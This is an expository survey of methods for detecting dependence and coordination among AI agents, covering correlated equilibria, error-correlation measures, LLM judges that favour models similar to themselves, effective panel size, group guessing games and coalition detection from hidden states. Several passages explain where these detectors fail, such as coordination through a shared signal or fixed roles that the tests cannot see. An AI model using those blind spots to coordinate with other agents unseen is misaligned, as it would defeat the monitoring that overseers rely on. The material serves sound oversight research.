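Agents can coordinate perfectly without influencing each other, and game theory describes exactly how. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium. A device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution p and gives each player only its own part as an instruction. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain, on average, by disobeying. For player X, with payoff u, this means that for every instruction x and every alternative x′,

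$$\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\big[u(x,y)-u(x',y)\big] \ge 0$$

and the same must hold for player Y with its own payoff.

Suppose two agents, X and Y, must each choose job A or job B, and both score 1 if the jobs differ and 0 if they match. If each flips its own coin, they succeed half the time. Suppose instead that both read a shared random bit. When it is 0, X takes A and Y takes B, and when it is 1 they swap, so they always succeed. An agent whose instruction is A knows that the other is taking B, so switching would lower its score from 1 to 0, and the condition holds. Neither agent influences the other, since each would follow the bit whatever the other did.

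An investigator who can't see the signal can still compare the joint result with what independent agents would achieve. Let g(x, y) be 1 if a combination of choices succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rate is the average of g over the joint table. If the agents chose independently, with the same individual frequencies, p(x)p(y) would replace p(x, y). The difference between the two rates is the excess:

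$$\Delta = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,g(x,y) - \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y)\,g(x,y)$$

If the agents choose independently, Δ is zero, so a value reliably different from zero means their choices are not independent. In the job example, each agent takes A half the time, so independent agents would succeed in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of episodes. With the shared signal they always succeed, so Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A shuffled baseline, which pairs X's choice in one episode with Y's in another, estimates the independent success rate. Detecting a small Δ takes many episodes, because two agents flipping coins have about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 60 out of 100.

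Mutual information limits how large the excess Δ can be. By Pinsker's inequality, Δ ≤ √(½ ln 2 × I(X;Y)), with mutual information in bits. For agents that share 0.32 bits, the limit is about 0.33. If two agents' choices share almost no information, this kind of coordination can explain almost none of their success.

The test does not detect coordination through fixed roles, just as mutual information did not detect the fixed timetable. If X always takes A and Y always takes B, Δ is zero, because independent agents with the same action frequencies would also always succeed.

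A positive excess can also arise without coordination. Suppose X tends to take A when its input is long and Y tends to take A when its input is short, because of unrelated quirks in their training. If both receive the same input, they will often choose different jobs, so Δ will be positive. Comparing only episodes with inputs of similar length would remove this excess. But adjusting for the shared bit in the same way would also remove the excess produced by real coordination. Among episodes in which the bit is 0, X always takes A and Y always takes B, so Δ is zero. It is also zero among episodes in which the bit is 1.

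In larger groups, comparing pairs of agents is not enough. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and they succeed when an even number of them choose 1. If two choose by independent fair coin flips and the third chooses the exclusive-or of their choices, the group always succeeds, but every pair of agents is independent. The investigator has to compare the group's success rate with the rate expected if all three chose independently, which is one half. The investigator also has to define success before analysing the log, since almost any log will contain some combination of actions that is more common than chance would suggest.

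Interventions can narrow down the explanations that the test leaves open. Suppose an experimenter sets X's choice at random. The pair will still succeed every time if Y watches X and takes the other job, but only half the time if both agents follow a shared bit. To check whether the agents use the bit to make their choices fit together, the experimenter can tell them that they now have to choose the same job. If they were adjusting to the task, at least one of them should change how it responds to the bit. If they merely have opposite habits in responding to the bit, they will keep choosing different jobs and fail every time.

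## Comparing agents that never interact

The simplest way to study dependence between agents is to give many models the same questions in separate sessions and check whether they make mistakes on the same ones. The models have no contact and no joint result to produce, so they can't influence one another or coordinate, and any dependence must come from common causes. For the same reason, this method can't show how the models would affect one another if they were connected, or whether they could act together.

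Question difficulty is a common cause in every such study. Models that tend to fail on hard questions will fail together even if they share nothing but the test questions. Researchers disagree about how much of the dependence difficulty explains, and the answer depends partly on how they measure dependence.

### Six measures on one table

Suppose models X and Y each answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, with four options per question, and each gets 80 right:

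| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| X wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

On the 10 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option 6 times.

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, which is (70 + 6)/100 = 76% here. Accuracy alone explains most of this agreement. Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. If they picked wrong options at random, they would give the same answer on a third of that 4%, so they would agree on about 65% of questions overall. With 90% accuracy they would agree on 81%, and with 50% accuracy on 33%. Raw agreement therefore rises as models become more accurate, even if their errors are unrelated.

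Agreement when both are wrong avoids this problem by leaving out every question that either model gets right. X and Y give the same wrong answer on 6 of the 10 questions they both get wrong, or 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. However, it doesn't measure how often the models fail together. Independent models with the same accuracy would both be wrong on only 4 questions instead of 10.

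The correlation of errors measures that excess. Code each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let e_X and e_Y be the two error rates and e_XY the share of questions that both get wrong. Then

$$\phi = \frac{e_{XY}-e_Xe_Y}{\sqrt{e_X(1-e_X)\,e_Y(1-e_Y)}} = \frac{0.10-0.04}{0.16} = 0.375$$

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, starts from the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

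$$k = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_Xa_Y+(1-a_X)(1-a_Y)$$

where a_X and a_Y are the accuracies. Here c_obs is 0.80 and c_exp is 0.68, so k is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. This equals the correlation of errors because X and Y are equally accurate. Neither measure takes account of which wrong option a model chose, so the 4 questions on which X and Y made different mistakes count as similarity.

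Goel and colleagues propose a measure that separates different mistakes and also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, with new definitions of observed and expected agreement:

$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{o} p_X(o\mid q)\,p_Y(o\mid q)$$

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar p_X\,\bar p_Y + (1-\bar p_X)(1-\bar p_Y)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_q\frac{1}{m_q-1}$$

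N is the number of questions, m_q is the number of options for question q, and p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. A researcher who has only the final answers can give each chosen option a probability of 1. For X and Y, observed agreement is then 0.76 and expected agreement is 0.653, so CAPA is 0.107/0.347 = 0.31.

The probabilities matter most when a model's leading options are nearly tied. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their final answers differ although the models are almost identical. CAPA's observed agreement is then 0.50, whereas comparing only the final answers would give 0. But CAPA can also miss similarity. If two copies of one model give the right option 0.7 and each of the three wrong options 0.1 on every question, observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero even though the models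 are identical. CAPA is above zero only if the models' confidence varies together from question to question, or if they give higher probability to the same wrong options.

Finally, residual correlation removes the effect of difficulty. A researcher subtracts each model's expected error rate at a question's level of difficulty from its actual result on that question, then correlates the remainders. Suppose that other models' results divide the questions into 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones, and that X and Y make all their mistakes on the hard ones. Each is then wrong on 40% of the hard questions, so independent models would fail together on 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 8 questions. The original expectation was 4 shared failures and the actual number was 10, so difficulty accounts for 4 of the 6 extra failures. The covariance of the remainders is (10 − 8)/100 = 0.02 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 =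 0.12, which gives a residual correlation of 0.17.

| Measure | X and Y | Independent models of equal accuracy | Separates different wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 65% | Yes |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% | Yes |
| Correlation of errors | 0.375 | 0 | No |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | 0 | No |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0 | Yes |
| Residual correlation | 0.17 | 0 | No |

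### Shared mistakes on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards that record models' answers to test questions. The leaderboard on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

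When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Most of these questions had ten options. On Helm, where every question had four, the figures were 60% and 33%. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs exceeded the random baseline.

Some pairs were much closer than that. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Such close agreement is hard to explain without a common origin, but a researcher can't tell from the answers what that origin was.

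A regression across all pairs found that, on Hugging Face, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often when both were wrong, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, models from the same developer agreed only 2.2 points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. When both models were wrong on Helm, two strong models from different developers were therefore more likely to agree than two average models from the same developer.

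However, random guessing among the wrong options is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 80% of mistaken models choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two mistaken models will agree 66% of the time even if their errors are independent. The same problem complicates the result on accuracy, because the questions that strong models still get wrong may be mostly those with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Agreement on errors could then rise with accuracy even if the models did not become more alike in other ways.

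Shared judgements can do harm even when models never interact. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms screening the same applicants, using real CVs. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

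### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. A judge without an answer key tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models. They measured each judge's similarity to each model separately, by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves after adjustment for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

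Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

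Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

### What counts as difficulty

Kohli also tested whether item difficulty, measured by disagreement among the 100 people, could explain these correlations. The baseline shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which kept the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explained little.

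*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) used leaderboard data similar to that of Kim and colleagues but reached a different result. When its statistical model allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess correlation between AI models became much smaller or changed sign. The results also depended on which AI models were in the sample.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of difficulty. Kohli estimated it from people, while *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* estimated it from the models' own answers. If most models misread a phrase that people find easy, their failures count as shared errors under a human measure of difficulty. Under a model-based measure, the question counts as hard, so adjusting for difficulty also removes the shared weakness. Kohli's data contain a likely example. Wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the mistakes on items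 that every judge got wrong, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

Adjusting for the models' own failure rates can also produce negative correlations automatically. If a researcher subtracts each question's average failure rate from every model's result on that question, the remainders sum to zero, so when one model is above the average, others must be below it. This makes the average covariance between models slightly negative, even if they share many weaknesses.

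The right adjustment depends on the purpose. Someone who relies on a panel of judges needs the unadjusted correlation, because errors that coincide are equally harmful whatever their cause. For an investigator who suspects that two models have a common origin, a baseline from other models is more useful, because it shows whether the two are more alike than other models are.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared the shared failures of 18 models against a baseline. For each pair, they used the other 16 models to estimate each question's difficulty and the appeal of each wrong option. They gave more weight to shared failures on easy questions, which are harder to explain by chance. The more a pair's shared failures exceeded the baseline, the less reliable one model's approval of the other's answers tended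 to be. The rank correlation between excess shared failures and this loss of reliability was 0.51 on new multiple-choice questions and 0.44 on maths problems.

The maths result is fragile because it depended on how strongly the researchers weighted easy questions. The correlation was 0.03 without weighting and between 0.18 and 0.28 with heavier weights. Kuai and colleagues also state that their method does not identify the cause of the dependence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge, but its data also could not separate the possible causes, which included overly literal reading, shared training and a reluctance to give top marks.

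### Predicting which models will fail together

Models' ordinary writing may be a better guide to their independence than their developers' names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, since texts with common patterns compress better together. To remove the effects of text length and character frequency, they adjusted for the result they got with the characters in random order.

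They then measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, as a share of the cases in which at least one of the two was wrong. For X and Y above, this would be 6/30 = 20%. They corrected for chance using a baseline from the other 36 models.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.22, and it shrank to −0.11 when meaning was measured differently. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave modestly fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups with equally accurate members, 11.4 per 100 questions compared with 12.7.

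### Independent on one prompt, correlated across prompts

Models' answers can be independent within a single prompt but strongly correlated across prompts. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana et al., 2026) asked eight language-model classifiers whether a chatbot's response was unsafe. Each classifier was called 100 times on each of 20 prompts, and each prompt contained a different response. Within a single prompt, the average correlations between two classifiers' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15. With all the prompts pooled, correlations reached 0.69.

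The prompt plays the same role here as the hidden coin that both agents copied in system A. On any one prompt, only the random choice of words varies between calls, and it is separate for each classifier, so the answers are independent. Across prompts, the classifiers' probabilities of answering "unsafe" rise and fall together, which produces the correlation.

Khalaf and colleagues also checked all eight classifiers together by comparing their total correlation on each prompt with a shuffled baseline. One of the 20 prompts showed significant dependence at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance. Separate calls with fresh random numbers should give this result. Dependence within a prompt could have meant that the calls shared a cache or a random seed, so the test also serves as a check on the experiment.

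The correlation of 0.69 is between answers rather than errors, so it does not measure shared mistakes. Two perfect classifiers would have a correlation of 1 across prompts, because some of the responses were unsafe and others were not.

### The effective number of independent agents

Correlation reduces the value of asking several agents. Suppose n agents are each wrong with probability p, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the share of agents that are wrong includes n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

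$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[np(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

For independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective number is the number of independent agents that would have the same variance as the correlated group:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten agents with r = 0.64 count as 10/6.76, or about 1.5, independent agents. A hundred would count as 1.55, and no number of agents could exceed 1/0.64 = 1.56. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that it is exact only if all pairs have the same correlation.

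Kohli's nine judges count as only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people count as 4 to 6 independent judges, but this comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of the same people, so a majority of them could never be wrong on the same item.

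Repeating a question to one model adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of each item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt. Repeated calls on one prompt are still independent observations of what the model tends to answer, but if it tends to give the wrong answer, more calls won't correct it. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows formally that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

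A low effective number is a warning only if r is the correlation of errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used the correlation of votes instead. Five models voted on whether software packages contained cryptography, and the number of positive votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would for independent voters. This implies a correlation of 0.52 and an effective number of 1.6. But accurate models should vote alike, because some packages contain cryptography and others do not, and five perfect models would have an effective number of 1 by this method.

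### Similar reports and shared evidence

Agents that never interact may also have read the same source, and their reports may not reveal it. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say it is true. The probability that the claim is true rises to 70% if one report is a copy of the other, and to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, if their errors are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses this example to prove that no rule based only on the reports and their accuracy can give the correct probability in both cases.

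Bara then tested for the problem with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Each memo was slightly wrong about the company's revenue. For 300 companies, the model read one memo up to 32 separate times, and an analyst's formula combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate, the formula's 95% range contained the true revenue for 94% of companies. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was so narrow that it contained the true revenue for only 26%. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, it contained the true revenue for 93%.

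A second experiment separated the effect of similar wording from that of shared evidence. For each of 200 companies, four reports drew on either one memo or four different ones. Software replaced the written explanation in each report with stock text, in either similar or varied wording, and left the estimates unchanged. A program grouped the reports by text similarity, as a system might do to remove duplicates. Varying the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

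This result was partly built into the experiment. The software chose the stock text without reading the reports, so the number of memos could not affect the wording. The experiment shows that a filter based on similarity can fail badly, but not how often one would fail on reports that agents write themselves. Agents writing from the same memo might repeat its figures or phrases, which would help a filter detect the common source.

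A log of what each agent read is better evidence of shared sources than the wording of its report. But a log is not enough on its own, because the agents may also misread a source in the same way. In the experiment with repeated readings, the model's reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. When a formula allowed for the shared memo but treated reading errors as independent, its ranges contained the true revenue for as few as 85% of companies. Allowing for both the shared memo and the correlated errors brought this back to between 94% and 95%.

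### From test questions to agent tasks

Nearly all these studies compare single answers or judgements, but an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. Tieman and Markou leave tool use and multi-agent systems to future work. They point out that an agent's outputs become its inputs, through code or messages, so biases that models share could compound. Two agents whose errors are only slightly correlated on test questions might therefore often fail together on long tasks.

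Two copies of the same model can also diverge. If they choose the same action at each step with probability 0.9, the chance that they are still on the same path after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Once their paths separate, they face different files, error messages and choices, so their mistakes cannot be compared on a common set of questions.

Comparing only whether each agent completed the task gives one observation per agent and task, however long the task is. It also treats giving up and deleting the wrong files as the same failure. Comparing intermediate steps would require starting both agents from the same saved state, with the same files and history. Even then, the correlation would describe agents working separately, and it could change once they could read each other's work.

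## Experiments that test whether a group acts together

An experiment on coordination needs a task in which success depends on how the agents' actions combine, which separate test questions don't provide. It also helps if the experimenter can change something that coordinating agents would react to, such as their partner, their instructions or a rival's price.

### A game that identical agents rarely win

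In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a guessing game that other researchers had designed for people. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents cannot send messages, do not see each other's guesses and do not know how many others are playing.

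Suppose the target is 87. The prompts recommend binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range still open. If all ten agents do this in the same way, their total is always a multiple of ten. They all guess 8 and get 80, which is too low, then all guess 9 and get 90, which is too high, and they alternate between the two forever. To win, the agents have to make different guesses. For example, three could guess 8 while seven guess 9, but they have no direct way to agree on who does which. Groups of people solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

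Riedl ran 200 groups of agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got only the rules and the advice on binary search. In the persona condition, each agent also got a short character description, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and also told agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement the group. Riedl calls this a theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think. The conditions were randomised, so any reliable difference between them is an effect of the prompts.

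### Three tests and two shuffles

Riedl's tests use the agents' guesses rather than their stated reasons. For each round, the analysis subtracts an equal share of the target (8.7 in the example) from each guess and codes the result as high or low. The group's error, V, is the sum of the guesses minus the target, also coded as high or low.

The pairwise test measures synergy between two agents, meaning the information about their next two guesses that their current guesses give only in combination. Riedl takes the median over all 45 pairs in a group. The main analysis uses Williams and Beer's redundancy rule, and a robustness check uses minimum mutual information. Riedl calls the second rule conservative, although overestimating redundancy makes synergy look larger, as explained earlier.

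The whole-minus-parts test is the practical criterion mentioned earlier. It compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the agents' guesses predict it one at a time:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here X_{k,t} is agent k's coded guess in round t. A positive score means that the total contains more information about the next error than the sum of the information in each individual guess.

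The triplet test uses two numbers. I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, and G₃ is how much of it is missing from the best pair among the three:

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{12},\,I_{13},\,I_{23})$$

If I₃ is high and G₃ is near zero, the agents' behaviour is closely tied to the group's error, but a third agent adds nothing beyond what two provide.

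Riedl compares these measures with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which keeps the total the same but removes any stable roles, such as that of an agent that always guesses low. The second rearranges the data in time. Riedl describes it in the main text as shifting the agents' histories to break their alignment with each other, but in the appendix as moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. Moving whole rounds together leaves each agent's guess next to the guesses that others made at the same moment, so it breaks the order of rounds more than the alignment between agents.

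The baselines are essential because small samples inflate information measures. If an agent's guesses are unrelated to the group's error and we observe only ten steps from one round to the next, the guesses will seem by chance to carry about 0.09 bits about the next error. Over ten agents this adds up to 0.9 bits, almost the 1-bit maximum of the first term in S. The pairwise test has more possible outcomes, so unrelated data of the same length would show about 0.7 bits of total information between the two agents' present and future guesses. To correct for this, Riedl smooths the estimates and subtracts the median for the shuffled data. S cannot exceed 1 bit, but corrected scores run as high as 4.9, so for some groups most of the score comes from the correction.

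### What the prompts changed

The three conditions had no significant difference in success, but the measures differed:

| Result for GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected whole-minus-parts score above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| I₃ above zero | No | No | Yes |
| G₃ above zero | Slightly (p = 0.026) | No | No |

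Agents with personas also differed more consistently from one another, and those with the extra instruction differed most. Some of their written reasoning shows them adjusting to imagined partners. One agent chose 8 to cover the lower end in case somebody else picked 9 or 10.

Riedl concludes that the instruction turned collections of agents into integrated groups with complementary roles. The best evidence for this is the increase in I₃, which appeared only with the instruction and was very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for synergy is much less stable. When Riedl coded guesses into three levels and removed a straight-line trend over time, the plain and persona conditions showed pairwise synergy and the instructed groups did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead removed the behaviour of a simple binary-search program, only the instructed groups showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the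 second baseline because it is closer to what uncoordinated agents would do. This is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on how well one simple program represents such agents.

The whole-minus-parts result also needs careful interpretation. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, yet the combined p-value for all groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. With Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups passed and the combined p-value was 1. The combined result must therefore depend on something other than the share of groups that passed, such as many near misses or a few extremely small p-values.

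Riedl then tested whether the measures predicted success, using only the first ten rounds because groups that fail play for longer and so have more time to develop structure. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each was associated with more success when the other was high. Riedl suggests that a group needs both different contributions and a common direction. This is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise synergy or redundancy, and 23% of groups had finished before the tenth round, so Riedl had to reweight the rest to account for them. The instruction's estimated effect on success through synergy was 3.4 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

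Four other models give further reason for caution about performance:

| Share of groups that succeeded | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas alone did better than the plain prompt with every model, but adding the instruction reduced success with three of the four. Alibaba's Qwen3 often got stuck in its reasoning. An agent that had seen 8 turn out too low and 9 too high would keep rereading the rules, sometimes without taking into account that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

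### Shared feedback or mutual adjustment

All ten agents use the same weights, read similar prompts and receive the same feedback. These common causes could produce much of what the tests detect. If every agent lowers its guess after "too high", their guesses will move together and help predict the group's next error, even if no agent thinks about the others. Personas could add stable differences between agents, because a cautious character might change its guess less than a bold one.

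The agents have some causal influence on one another, because one agent's guess can push the total above the target, and everyone then sees "too high". But this channel carries only one bit of feedback per round for the whole group. Riedl attributes the triplet result to agents aligning with this common signal instead of forming ties with particular partners.

Neither shuffle can separate a shared reaction to feedback from deliberate adjustment to others. Swapping guesses within a round keeps the total but removes personal habits as well as roles, and rearranging guesses over time disrupts both the shared reaction and the adjustment. A better control would give a group recorded feedback from another group with the same target. The agents would still have the same weights, prompts and kind of signal, but their guesses could no longer affect one another. Riedl does not claim to identify causal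 direction beyond the order of events, and warns against reading the results as evidence of sophisticated cognition.

Riedl and Rosas use these experiments to support their proposal, described earlier, to base claims of emergence on synergy. They object that people call a system "more than the sum of its parts" for different reasons, such as better performance than a single agent or interactions between components, so the claims can't be compared. Their criterion would at least make each claim specific enough to be proved wrong. They accept that theory does not determine which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use.

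They also describe successive levels of evidence: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its cause, and controlling and predicting it. The prompt experiments show some control over the measures but do not identify what passes between agents. Riedl and Rosas cite work inside language models in which disabling the components with the most synergy damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. An experimenter could similarly replace one agent in a guessing group halfway through and see whether the others compensate.

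### Looking for coalitions inside the agents

If shared feedback can make behaviour look coordinated, the agents' internal states might be better evidence of coordination. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) trained twelve small neural networks in three groups of four and rewarded members of a group for choosing the same action. They then estimated the mutual information between each pair of networks' hidden states, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. An algorithm split the twelve networks where the mutual information was lowest, then split the resulting parts again.

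In four of five training runs, the first split cleanly separated one group from the others. When two agents changed groups during training, the pattern of mutual information changed to match the new groups. Rewards showed the change only briefly before returning to their earlier level.

The control experiment used twelve separately trained networks. Each learned to imitate the fixed program assigned to its group, so members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time when they saw the same input. Standard clustering of their behaviour found three perfect coalitions. When each network received a different random input, however, the hidden states showed almost no grouping. Mutual information was only 1.01 times as high within the groups the algorithm proposed as between them. When Berg and colleagues gave all the networks the same inputs, three false coalitions appeared in the hidden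 states too.

This control shows how misleading behavioural agreement can be, but it is a weak test of the method. Networks that receive independent inputs and never communicate have independent hidden states whatever they have learned, so there was no dependence to detect. In the main experiment, every member of a group received the same target as part of its input, and no network could see another's action. The dependence between their hidden states during measurement could only have come from these shared inputs. The method therefore identified which agents shared a signal. Those agents had learned to use the signal to match one another, but agents that merely read the same document could produce a similar map.

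Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single language model, a small Qwen model. They gave it sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave and treated its internal states at the four names as the agents. The method found the teams that the sentences described in all five sets of prompts. But when a sentence called Alice and Bob a team while describing Alice as working with Carol, the method grouped the names by team label rather than by who was working together.

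Berg and colleagues note, among other limits, that the method compares only pairs, so it can miss synergy in larger groups, and that mutual information cannot distinguish interaction from common inputs. They suggest using the method to flag possible coalitions for closer study, and do not claim that it detects collusion or intent.

### Partners that share a convention

Changing the partner is a more direct way to find out where coordination comes from. In the cat-and-dog game described earlier, players can rely on a light with no agreed meaning, which scores either 10 or −10 points, or remove the wall for a guaranteed 5. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write complete programs for both players, then tested each program paired with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models.

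| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Programs that Gemini wrote in separate runs coordinated almost perfectly with each other, as did GPT-5.2's, but both models' programs coordinated badly with those of other models. The explanation has to be a common cause, because each program was finished before it met its partner and neither could have influenced how the other was written. Two Gemini programs share the model's weights and the prompt, which lead to the same arbitrary choice of signal. If one program is replaced by a program from another company's model, the game and the prompt stay the same but the weights are no longer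 shared, and the score falls from 10 to −1.6.

The other three models show that shared weights aren't always enough for coordination. Two programs by Claude Opus 4.5 mostly chose opposite signals, but the size of that failure is uncertain because there were only three pairs of programs per model. Models that played the game directly instead of writing programs could also fail to coordinate with a copy of themselves. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast had a joint score of zero or less in 53% of games with itself.

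Models from different companies can also share a convention. In a small card game with two equally good signalling systems, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10. The models independently matched A to 1 and C to 2, a habit that probably comes from text they all trained on. The cat-and-dog game has no such obvious order. Some programs put "on" before "off" and matched "on" with "cat", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and so matched "off" with "cat".

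Newer models do much better with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write and test programs for cooperative games. The programs were meant to play well with partners they had never met, but the agents could test each program only with copies of itself. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 213 points when paired with themselves and 211 when paired with programs from separate runs. Conventional agents trained by playing with themselves fell from 195 to 40. Programs by different newer models also worked well together, scoring higher than any earlier method had even when paired with separate runs of the same method.

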